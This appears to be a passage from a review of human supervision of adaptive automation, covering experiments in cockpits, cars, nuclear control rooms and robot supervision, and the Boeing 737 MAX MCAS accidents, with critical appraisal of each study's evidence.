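The trials described above varied how much automation people had. A German project instead built a system that determines how strongly to intervene. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, describe an "associate system" for military helicopters whose crews also direct several drones. The commander manages the mission and the drones, and the other pilot flies. The associate system acts as an artificial third crew member and is supposed to leave the other two alone for as long as possible.

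To do this, it keeps a model of the mission, divided into small tasks. It works out what the pilots are doing from their button presses, speech and gaze, and compares this with the plan. For each task, it stores the demand on eight mental resources, such as reading text, judging positions, using the hands and speaking. It can then predict an overload by running the plan forward and combining the demands of simultaneous tasks.

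The system may respond to a predicted overload, a neglected task or a sudden event, such as a threat to a drone. It first checks whether the crew is already dealing with the problem. If not, it chooses how much help to give:

- If the crew can fit the extra task in, it displays a message and highlights the relevant objects on the map.
- If the extra task would overload the crew, it simplifies the work, for instance by offering a solution that takes one button press or by raising the level of automation of a task.
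- If the crew cannot cope and the risk is high, it does the task itself, announces this aloud and adds it to a list on the screen.

In one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached. The pilot was busy taking off and locating the helicopter on the map, and had not completed the after-takeoff checklist, which includes switching on the defences. The associate system completed it instead. The pilot gave it 6 out of 7 for support and for timing.

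The researchers examined 45 interventions with the trained military pilots who had experienced them:

| Pilots' judgment | Share of interventions |
| --- | --- |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| Its type suited the situation | 93% |
| Its timing was appropriate | 78% |
| The type of intervention was clear | 78% |
| The pilot had had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
| It took over too much work | 11% |
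| It gave too little support | 14% |

Brand and Schulte also report that the system several times prevented the loss of the helicopter, for instance by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. These results are encouraging for machine-initiated help, since an overloaded pilot who has forgotten the landing gear will not ask anyone to lower it. However, pilots were unsure what type of intervention the system had made in about 10 of the 45 cases, and Brand and Schulte suggest announcing changes in advance.

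The pilots never flew the same missions without the system, so nobody knows how many of the forgotten tasks they would have remembered in time, or whether they forgot more because they had it. The ratings also cover only interventions that took place, not occasions when the system should have intervened and did not. Brand and Schulte chose an exploratory study because qualified pilots are scarce and no two complex missions unfold in quite the same way. Those are good reasons, but the system still needs to be compared with simpler automation.

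### Watching the road and still crashing

In the helicopter, the machine checked whether the pilots were attending to the right task. Many cars with driver assistance make a simpler check, that the driver is looking ahead or holding the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether this simpler check is enough, using 106 drivers in real cars on a Swedish test track.

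The participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Their test car steered itself and kept its distance behind another car at about 70 km/h, and they had to supervise it throughout. After the test car had driven nearly faultlessly for 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around a stationary dummy car or a filled garbage bag about three seconds before the test car would reach the obstacle.

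In the first of three experiments, the test car braked and avoided the obstacle by itself. In the other two it did nothing, and 76 drivers had to steer or brake. Some had received written instructions that stressed their responsibility to step in. Others had received training about a week earlier, with videos and examples of what the car could not handle. Drivers got warnings to look at the road if their attention wandered, and some also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

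The reminders kept drivers looking ahead and holding the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle, and all 21 were looking at it. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the threat but did not understand that they had to act. Half an hour of good driving by the car had apparently led them to expect it to deal with the obstacle, whatever instructions they had been given.

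The 28% combines results from different obstacles, instructions and reminders, so it is not a general crash rate for assisted driving. Some drivers may have judged that a garbage bag was safe to drive over, and people expect someone to have thought of the dangers on a test track with a safety driver on board. The main finding is still hard to dismiss, because the drivers had been told that the car had limits, and a system that monitored only their eyes and hands would have rated many of them as ready to take over.

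Related experiments in Sweden suggest a remedy for some failures. When an automated car issued a takeover request before the same kind of obstacle appeared, none of the drivers crashed. The request removes doubt about whose job it is to act. But the car has to detect in time that it is about to reach its limits, and supervisors have the most difficulty when it fails to do so.

Drivers may also respond late without crashing. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed. They began their first useful manoeuvre significantly later than when they drove by hand, with less time left before a potential collision. In manual driving, most had responded to hazards before the situation became urgent.

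### What nuclear designers built

The nuclear industry has adopted adaptive automation cautiously. O'Hara and Higgins report that its adaptive systems let operators command the changes in automation. They consider other triggers unlikely in the near future.

General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a control system with three levels of automation for normal operations. Operators can do the work by hand, let the system monitor the plant and advise them, or let it carry out the actions. Even at the highest level, the system cannot change a safety system and must prompt the operators to do it.

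NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors, all run from one control room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a minimum crew of six licensed operators, or one for every two reactors, so the plant needs a great deal of automation. When O'Hara and Higgins visited in 2016, the design divided the startup of a reactor into automated sequences, and operators checked the result of each sequence before starting the next. If the concentration of boron in the cooling water needed changing, the automation recommended an action, which the operator could accept, modify or reject. NuScale also planned for operators to do automated jobs by hand from time to time to maintain their skills.

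Some changes in the NuScale design happened automatically. After a sudden reactor shutdown, the system silenced that reactor's alarms so that operators could concentrate on the important ones, and the large overview screen switched to information about the event. These changes affect what operators see and hear, but the operators still decide what to do with the plant. Automatic triggers are sensible here because a badly timed change of display does less harm than a badly timed change of control, although it could still hide something the operators need.

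Operators mostly prefer to command changes in automation themselves, since this keeps them in charge and avoids surprises. Experienced pilots similarly prefer automation that waits for their consent. There are also technical reasons to leave changes to operators. Sensors that movement can disturb are poorly suited to a control room, and O'Hara and Higgins found little guidance on where to set the threshold for a change. They also stress that a machine can have the authority to act but not the responsibility, which stays with the crew.

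However, Rouse's point that people can be too busy to ask for help also applies to these crews. With one operator for every two reactors, they have less spare capacity than crews in a conventional control room, so it is worth testing how much effort commanding the automation takes when several reactors have problems at once.

### Proving that the whole control room works

Designers test this sort of claim through integrated system validation. Licensed crews work through normal operations, equipment failures and emergencies on a full simulator of the nearly finished control room, with its real displays, procedures and staffing. Evaluators set criteria beforehand, such as completing a critical action within the available time. If the crews do not meet them, the designers have to find out why and correct the design.

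Validation tests the whole design together, unlike a laboratory comparison of two levels of automation, because crews who manage the automation and the alarms well separately may fail when they have to do both. If the crews succeed, the result supports the design as a whole but doesn't show which features helped. A badly designed automation mode could pass because a good procedure made up for it.

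A perfect score in a small test proves little about rare failures. If eight crews all handle a particular failure, as many as 31% of all crews could still fail to handle it, at 95% confidence.

The choice of scenarios matters just as much. If the automation in the tests always works or always signals that it has stopped, the crews never have to detect that it is acting on false data. The Berlin and Volvo results suggest including failures in which the automation appears normal, and placing some of them after a long trouble-free period.

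Licensed crews are too scarce for researchers to test every idea with them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run three large experiments to develop ways of studying common control-room tasks with novices, balancing realism against laboratory control. Other researchers continue to compare levels of automation for nuclear procedures. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) examined how these levels affect workload and trust. Such studies can narrow down the designs worth building, but a crew's response to a rare failure has to be tested with professional operators.

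## Experiments on helping supervisors decide when and how to intervene

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes an authority level at which the automation carries out its plan unless the supervisor intervenes. Miller warns that the intervention may come too late or make the system unstable, and that the supervisor might need help intervening. He adds that this makes human-in-the-loop experiments more important.

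To see where help might be useful, suppose that a person supervises a robot that explores a tunnel by itself. To intervene well, the supervisor has to:

1. notice that the robot has stopped making progress
2. understand whether it is stuck or still working out a route
3. judge whether a new instruction would do better than waiting
4. choose a form of action, such as stopping the robot, giving it a new destination or driving it by hand
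5. carry out the action in time
6. hand control back and check that the robot is exploring again

Most experiments test help with one or two of these steps, and that help is wasted if the supervisor fails at the next one. Reminders kept the Volvo drivers' eyes on the road, but some of them still hit an obstacle while looking straight at it. Those drivers needed help to realize that the car would not avoid it.

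### Showing what the automation is doing

Much automation has several modes, or settings that determine what it will do next. A supervisor who is wrong about the current mode may take an action that is sensible in another mode but harmful in this one. O'Hara and Higgins describe an analysis by Silva and Hansman (2015) of how such errors arise when pilots use flight management systems, with a remedy for each case.

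| What goes wrong | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- |
| The mode changes, but the pilot thinks it is the same | A conspicuous display of the current mode |
| The mode stays the same, but the pilot thinks it has changed | Training, and procedures for checking the mode |
| The mode changes, but the pilot thinks it has changed to a different one | A display combined with checks |

Designers can easily overlook the second case. If a pilot presses a button and the system does not register it, an alert for mode changes will not go off, because the mode has not changed.

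Pilots often miss mode changes that they did not command, partly because cockpits show them mainly on visual displays. A sound can alert someone who is looking elsewhere. *Investigation of multi-modal interface features for adaptive automation of a human-robot system* (Kaber, Wright and Sheik-Nainar, 2006) studied both sound and visual cues to signal such changes. In Taylor's experiment, sounds seemed to help the students notice map changes.

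Supervisors also need to know what the automation is going to do and why. In a 2004 study by Roth and colleagues, drone operators could not properly assess the automation's plans unless they knew the reasons behind them and could modify them.

Miller and Funk (2001) designed a display of this kind for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an adaptive system for military helicopters. They first watched how helicopter crews worked together and found that crews spent about a third of their time discussing intentions, responsibilities and the situation. The display therefore showed the system's assessment of the general mission situation, the pilot's most important task and the copilot's most important task, along with the task the system itself was working on. The crew could correct any of these if they were wrong.

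Four crews of two pilots flew realistic missions in a simulator, half of them with the display and half without. Most of the pilots rated the display as considerably or extremely useful, and they rated their workload lower when they had it, but they did not think they performed better overall. The study is encouraging, but eight pilots' opinions cannot show whether the display helped them catch the system's mistakes. Being able to correct the system is probably as valuable as the information, because seeing a wrong inference only worries a pilot who cannot change it.

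The controls matter as well as the display. Mosier and colleagues (2012) had professional pilots use either an easy or a clumsy interface to a flight management system. The interface made no difference to situation awareness in routine flight, but the clumsy one reduced it when pilots had to do something unanticipated. Interventions are seldom routine, and testing the interfaces only in routine conditions would have missed this difference.

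### Interrupting a busy supervisor

An alert helps a supervisor notice one problem but may distract them from another. Researchers use the word "etiquette" for rules about when and how automation should communicate. Dorneich and colleagues (2012) give the example of a pilot who is landing, who should be interrupted with news of a landing gear malfunction but not with a baseball score.

Dorneich and colleagues tested such a rule in a simulated infantry platoon. Participants had to navigate, count the soldiers and civilians they saw, monitor manoeuvres, keep track of the overall situation and do arithmetic. Meanwhile, they received about three messages a minute when the load was low and about eight when it was high. A scheduler estimated each person's workload from brain and heart signals. When workload was high, the scheduler let only urgent messages through on the communications equipment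 and sent the rest as text to a small computer.

With the scheduler, people did better on the priority tasks but knew less about the lower-priority ones. The researchers considered this trade-off acceptable, but it would not be if an early sign of trouble looked unimportant, because the scheduler would then hide it from the supervisor at the busiest time. The experiment compared the scheduler only with no scheduler, so it doesn't show that the brain and heart measurements were needed. Sorting the messages all the time might have worked just as well.

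Some interruptions require the supervisor to make a decision. In a series of simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one person supervised a network of different types of unmanned vehicles, and the automation periodically prompted them to consider a new plan. More frequent prompts keep the plan up to date, but each one takes time to review. If a review takes 15 seconds, for example, a prompt every two minutes uses an eighth of the supervisor's time, and a prompt every 30 seconds uses half of it.

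Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of prompting operators to look at new plans. Higher rates increased workload and worsened the whole system's performance. Poor performance was also associated with disagreement among operators about when to accept a prompt.

The follow-up experiment, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, started people at one of three rates and let them change it. Most did, and they favoured particular intervals regardless of their starting rate. O'Hara and Higgins cite what appears to be the same experiment as evidence that letting operators control the rate is a simple way to reduce the disruption.

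That seems reasonable for routine improvements to a plan, where a delay does little harm, but it is a poor rule for warnings. An overloaded operator has a good reason to turn the prompts down, and that may be when the plan most needs attention. A designer could let people set the rate of optional prompts but not of urgent ones.

### Practising with failures

Training could help with every step, from noticing a failure to recovering from it. Wickens suggested that people can learn to expect the unexpected, and the best evidence for this comes from the Berlin space-capsule experiment. Students who had seen the aid fail early in the session were far less likely to follow its wrong advice later.

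This is a large difference for one brief experience, and such experience is more promising than written instructions, which did not prevent crashes on the Swedish test track. But the second failure came in the same session, with the same aid, and was again a wrong diagnosis, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last for months or extend to an unfamiliar kind of failure.

To test that, an experimenter would have to give one group practice with several kinds of failure, give another group the same amount of practice without failures, and test both much later on a failure neither had seen. Without the second group, a good result could be due to the extra practice alone. Practice with a single type of failure might do harm if it taught people to look only for that one.

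### Judging whether to overrule a suggestion

A supervisor who understands the situation still has to decide whether acting would improve it. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well drivers make such decisions when an automated car makes a suggestion that they have to follow or overrule. Their measure scores the driver's choice but does not predict whether taking over the steering will prevent an accident.

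They first asked 315 people to rate the outcomes of several decisions on a scale from −10 to 10, where the ends stood for extremes such as causing or saving a death. For a possible collision at an intersection, the average ratings were:

| Driver's decision | A car is coming | No car is coming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

The value of a decision is the average of its two possible outcomes, weighted by the probability p that the car's suggestion is correct. Suppose the car suggests not avoiding. Then

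value of following = p × 2.77 + (1 − p) × (−3.96)

value of avoiding anyway = p × 0.25 + (1 − p) × 5.57.

If the car is right 90% of the time, following is worth about 2.1 and avoiding about 0.8, so the driver should follow. If it is right only 60% of the time, following is worth about 0.1 and avoiding about 2.4. The two are equal when the car is right about 79% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compare the value of the best possible decisions (the "optimal perceived gain") with the value of the decisions a driver actually makes (the "actual achieved gain"). The gap is meant to show how far the driver fell short.

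In two experiments with 54 people each, participants watched simulated drives and pressed a key to accept or reject the car's suggestion about avoiding a collision, overtaking or choosing a route. With unlimited time they took 3.5 seconds on average and fell 15% short of the optimum. With limited time they did worse:

| Time allowed | Shortfall from the optimum |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5 seconds | 24% |
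| 1.5 seconds | 38% |
| 0.5 seconds | 49% |

In a hurry, people followed the car's suggestions about collisions more often and made more cautious choices about overtaking and routes.

The trend is believable, but the optimum is questionable because the rating scale stops at −10. With the other ratings unchanged, someone would have to rate a collision at about −17 for avoiding to be the better choice at 90% accuracy. Under the formula, it is therefore rational for drivers to accept a one-in-ten chance of a collision to save a little time, and irrational to refuse. Some of the measured shortfall may be reasonable caution.

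Zhang and colleagues then used the measure to decide when to sound an alert. They gave eight people three beeps before every suggestion, no beeps, or beeps only in the four types of situation where earlier participants had done badly. These were overtaking and route decisions with either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds to choose. Participants achieved 79% of the optimum with the selective alerts, 41% with constant ones and 29% with none. But the proportion of correct decisions was only 4.3% higher with selective than with constant alerts. A pilot test with four people gave similar results when the alerts combined sound and pictures.

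Eight people are too few for firm conclusions, and the trials were generated at random, so some conditions may have had easier trials. The system also did not detect when a particular driver was about to decide badly. Saving alerts for situations in which people usually decide badly is still a useful idea, because it requires no sensors on the driver, only earlier experiments that identified those situations.

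### Stopping an automatic process

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) used a game in which the only decision is when to stop. Each pump of a balloon on a screen earns a little money, but the player loses all of it if the balloon bursts.

In the first experiment, 55 students inflated some balloons by pressing a key for each pump. For other balloons, the computer pumped every 0.3 seconds until the student stopped it. On balloons that did not burst, the students averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. They therefore intervened to stop the computer earlier than they stopped pumping by hand.

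Each balloon burst at a random point between the 2nd and 45th pump. If every point was equally likely, stopping after 22 or 23 pumps would have earned the most, so by leading people to stop earlier, the computer's pumping moved them further from the best stopping point. A supervisor who stops a sound process too soon also causes a loss, though it is usually less conspicuous than an accident.

In the second experiment, with 43 students, the computer did all the pumping and the conditions differed in how much choice people had over starting it. On average, people stopped the pumping after 20.5 pumps when it started by itself, and after 21.7 when they chose the moment to start but not which key to press. They also felt less in control when it started by itself, and Chen and Zhang argue that this feeling explains the difference. However, the computer pumped every 0.1 seconds, so the difference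 amounts to about an eighth of a second, which would hardly affect the design of a control room.

The third experiment added a warning that appeared when a balloon was about half full. It appeared for 80%, 50% or 20% of the balloons, and the 51 students knew which rate applied. They let the computer pump 37.4 times on average with the most reliable warning and 32.5 times with the least reliable. Chen and Zhang describe this as greater risk-taking, but it could equally be a sensible use of information, because anyone who sees the warning knows that the balloon can hold nearly twice as much. The number of burst balloons did not differ significantly.

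The third experiment is the most relevant of the three for a designer. When people knew how reliable the warning was, they timed their interventions to suit it. Real supervisors usually have to learn a warning's reliability from experience, and they get little such experience when warnings are rare.

### What experienced supervisors do differently

Experience might teach people when to leave a machine alone. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with moderate knowledge of robotics or artificial intelligence and 5 experienced operators. Each participant watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by giving it a new destination (a waypoint). The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. The researchers then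 continued the simulation to estimate how much more of the tunnel the robot would have covered.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They tended to act on obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to solve the problem and more often set waypoints that led it away from where it had got stuck. In one tunnel, novices and the middle group sent the robot into the narrow passage causing the trouble.

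Robots covered significantly more ground after help from the experienced and middle groups than after help from novices or no help. Help from novices made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and the middle group only 4.2, so confidence is a poor guide to whose intervention the system should accept.

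In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Presumably, most interventions in this third tunnel addressed problems that did not require intervention.

The study provides limited evidence about expertise. It had only five experienced operators, and some had used this simulator for years, so their expertise may have been with this particular robot rather than robots in general. The main analysis also treats each person's four tunnels as if four different people had seen them, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Because each person could act only once, someone who stepped in early had no chance to correct a bad waypoint. In real use, an early attempt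 followed by a second one might work well.

Waiting also suits this job because little is lost if a robot sits against a tunnel wall for another 20 seconds, whereas a driver who gives an assisted car that long to fix a problem may be killed.

Most participants said they would prefer interventions to start with the robot asking for help, and all but two said they would help if it did. Jiang and colleagues suggest more guidance for novices and fewer interruptions for experts, but they did not test a robot that requested help. Such requests worked on the Swedish test track, but they depend on the machine detecting that it is in difficulty. A robot moving freely along the wrong passage in the third tunnel would probably not have asked for help.

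### Consent or exception

When the automation proposes an action, the form of intervention depends on what happens if the supervisor does nothing. Under management by consent, the automation cannot act until the supervisor agrees, whereas under management by exception it can act by itself unless the supervisor stops it. The boundary between the two falls between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-point scale.

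*Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent to both management by exception and full automation. The reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

The first two of these conditions fit the argument for letting a machine act near the end of a takeoff run. The third is also sensible, because an error in an unimportant task does little harm. But the pilots' reasons conflict when a task is both urgent and critical. Of the pilots surveyed, 78% had at some time been surprised by automation, which may help explain why so many wanted to approve its actions first.

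The survey tells us what pilots want, and it does not show that they catch more errors under consent. Approval protects against a bad proposal only if the person can recognize it as bad. Some of the Berlin students approved a wrong repair even after checking all the right readings. (Approval prompts for software agents depend on the same ability.)

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) examined when and why consent breaks down. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios, which tested how conflict type, time pressure and display design affected their ability to make informed decisions about the automation's proposals. These are the right factors to vary, because a display may show that the automation proposes a descent but leave out a consequence that would make the pilot refuse, and time pressure removes the chance to look for it.

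When automation needs the supervisor's consent to act, every second spent checking a proposal delays the action. Checking adds no delay when the automation waits a fixed time for a veto, as in the spacecraft experiment by Lorenz and colleagues. A designer who chooses consent should therefore make proposals quick to check as well as quick to approve.

### Delegating part of a task

Management by consent and management by exception are two levels on a longer scale of automation. A supervisor may want different levels for different parts of a job, and a delegation interface allows this. The supervisor assigns a task as a manager would to an assistant, in as much or as little detail as seems necessary. In Miller's example, one traveller tells an assistant only to get them to Los Angeles on Monday, while another specifies the website, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel.

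Miller separates three things that the supervisor can vary. One is how broad the task is. Another is which resources the automation may use, such as one drone or a whole squadron. The last is how much authority it has over each, for which Miller proposes these levels:

| Authority | What the automation may do |
| --- | --- |
| Full | Decide and act without reporting |
| Inform | Decide and act, but report what it did |
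| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in |
| Approval | Plan, but act only after approval |
| Recommend | Suggest plans and leave the supervisor to decide who carries them out |
| Monitor | Comment on the supervisor's own plan |
| None | Nothing |

In a mission to photograph a target, the automation might need approval to launch a drone, have full authority over the flight, and only recommend how to take the picture. Rules set in advance can limit how much authority a supervisor delegates for each task. For example, if a human must always approve the release of a weapon, no supervisor can let the automation release it without approval.

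Miller and his colleagues built this idea into an interface called Playbook, named after a sports team's set of rehearsed moves. When the operator calls a "play", the software starts a sequence of tasks and works out the details for the current situation. The operator can also specify some of the details or give the individual commands. Operators therefore save time in ordinary cases but can still intervene in a small part of the plan.

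*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) describes three experiments with a simple delegation interface. People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could use automated plays, control the robots manually with waypoints, or do both. According to O'Hara and Higgins, people won more often and finished faster with the flexible interface than with one that offered a single level of control. They also adapted better when the automation was ineffective. The advantage shrank as the number of robots grew.

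That last result matters because delegation is supposed to help people supervise more machines. Choosing how to delegate takes attention, and supervisors have less of it to spare with each extra robot. In the drone experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2010), a wider choice of automation levels was likewise associated with better target tracking but not with a better response to an unexpected event. There is therefore reasonable evidence that delegation interfaces help with routine supervision and with working around a weak automated tactic, but much weaker evidence that they help with surprises.

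### Intervening for a while and handing back

The last step gets little attention in most of these experiments, and many stop as soon as the person has acted. Herrmann (2026) centres a design proposal on this step in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary change in what an automated system does. It ends after a set time, an event or a single case, and the system then resumes its normal work.

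One of the examples is the automatic emergency brake in trucks. When cars cut in closely from a slip road, the brake may come on unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the brake for a preset time and signals when it is active again. An interface that offered a full range of such temporary changes would have six levels, ordered by the mental effort they require:

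| Level | Change to a running process | Change to a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Pause or reject | Stop automatic parking until some children have passed | Delay an order of goods until a storm is over |
| 2. Take fine control | Drive by hand through roadworks | Enter the special requirements of an emergency |
| 3. Change data, rules or thresholds | Lower the speed on a scenic road | Stop treating certain deliveries as urgent |
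| 4. Explore | Raise an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed | Avoid a road to see whether deliveries get faster |
| 5. Change the near future | Water the garden less for some days | Hold one type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6. Change several linked processes | Delay household appliances until the sun is out | Hold an order on which other deliveries depend |

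Herrmann also wants the interface to show who is in control at every moment, to make interventions quick to start, end and undo, and to record each one with the person's reasons. If people keep making the same intervention, the organization should change the system permanently.

This scheme has not been tested as a whole. Herrmann derived the order of the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments, and reports that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface. Single features exist, such as the party button that temporarily changes a heating system's schedule. The order is doubtful for some jobs. Pausing takes little effort in a car park, but a pilot cannot pause an aircraft, and stopping a chemical process may take more planning than adjusting it.

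Herrmann considers laboratory tests difficult because interventions respond to exceptional problems that nobody can anticipate or reproduce. This seems too pessimistic, since experimenters have staged exceptional failures for decades. Truck drivers in a simulator could use either an ordinary switch or the timed button, and drive long enough for some of those with the switch to forget to turn the brake back on. The researchers could count how often the brake was off when the driver needed it. They would also have to count how often the timed brake came back on while cars were still cutting in.

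## Accidents and records from systems in service

Accidents can reveal behaviour that experiments miss, because no simulator fully reproduces the surprise and danger of a real failure on an ordinary flight. But an accident has no comparison group, so investigators cannot observe how the same crew would have handled the same situation with a different design. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are unusually informative because investigators could compare what the crews did with what the manufacturer had assumed they would do.

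### How MCAS gained authority

The 737 MAX was a new version of an older airliner, with larger engines that Boeing mounted further forward and higher. The engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack passed a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS brought the nose down, without requiring the pilot's approval, by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

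Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would move it again after 5 seconds if the measured angle of attack was still high. To prevent this, they had to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches and then adjust the stabilizer by hand.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how MCAS developed. At first, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing then allowed MCAS to act at those speeds too and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees.

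MCAS also relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had already built a more limited version for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

### The four-second pilot

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted stabilizer movement, counter it with the normal controls and trim away the extra force at once. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which ends with using the cutout switches. It therefore rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". According to the Indonesian findings quoted by AirInsight, that rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

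The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, examined the assumption that pilots respond to a fault in 4 seconds. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), test pilots were to allow 1 second for recognizing a fault and 3 more before correcting it. Manufacturers seem to have used this instruction for test flights to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. The panel found no studies that supported the prediction. The 3-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

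The assumption mattered more once MCAS could move the stabilizer farther. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would reach the old limit in about 2 seconds and the new one in about 9. The table gives the movement from a single activation, assuming the same speed in both versions.

| Pilot responds after | Movement with the old limit | Movement with the new limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.1° |
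| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

A slow pilot had more than twice as much movement to correct as a prompt one under the new limit, but no more under the old limit.

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slow to stop a moving stabilizer. In a 2012 simulator test, the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot intervened. One Boeing pilot reacted in about 4 seconds with a colleague's help, while another took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer, assuming that not all pilots would recognize the problem quickly enough, asked whether Boeing should adopt that rating. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the finding, but Boeing could not find any record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

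This test used a steep turn, so it did not reproduce the later accidents. But with one failure in two attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The sensible response would have been to test many more pilots, preferably airline pilots who did not know what would happen.

### What the simulator tests left out

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested MCAS failures with pilots in an engineering simulator. After Boeing increased MCAS's authority in 2016, it repeated the assessment with pilots and left the hazard rating unchanged.

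The problem was that Boeing produced the failure by moving the simulated stabilizer as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier forces on the control column and noticed the nose going down. Boeing said it wanted to study the response to the movement, whatever had caused it.

On the accident flights, a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS. It also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about airspeed and altitude. Boeing's simulator tests included none of these other effects, so the test pilots had only one problem to deal with, while the accident crews had to work out which of several to deal with first. The regulators' panel adds that nobody had designed human factors tests for MCAS because nobody had marked it as needing special scrutiny.

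Boeing also misjudged repeated activation. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Someone else asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a Boeing engineer incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting decided that no redesign was necessary.

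Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation. After the first crash, Indonesian investigators tried repeated activation in a simulator and found that two activations without any correction made the control column too heavy to move.

### How three crews responded

Investigators know of three flights on which a false sensor reading set off MCAS:

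| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air 43, October 2018 | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, the same aircraft's next flight | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Used the cutout switches, but later apparently turned the motor back on | Crashed, killing 157 people |

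None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The first crew succeeded partly because a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit. According to Indonesia's official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), this pilot warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer complained that the controls were too heavy to hold back. The captain then turned off the motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight.

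The Ethiopian flight suggests that knowing about the switches was not enough. After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency order for a revised procedure, which told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and used them, but too late for this to solve the problem by itself. The aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. Shortly before the crash, the flight recorder captured two brief electric trim adjustments, which are possible only with the motor connected. MCAS then acted again.

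### How far the case supports more testing

The case supports the argument that more machine authority calls for more testing with people, because the added authority made a slow response more dangerous. It also shows that repeating a test is not enough. Putting more pilots through Boeing's simulator exercise would not have shown how they would cope with a shaking column and conflicting instruments. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly.

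MCAS arguably needed better engineering more than better experiments. The first two safety issues in the review by the FAA (2021) were its dependence on a single sensor and its repeated commands. If the software had compared both sensors, few pilots would ever have had to counteract it. But Boeing did not have to add that protection because of its hazard rating, which rested on the assumed pilot response. A realistic experiment could therefore have exposed the need for the engineering change.

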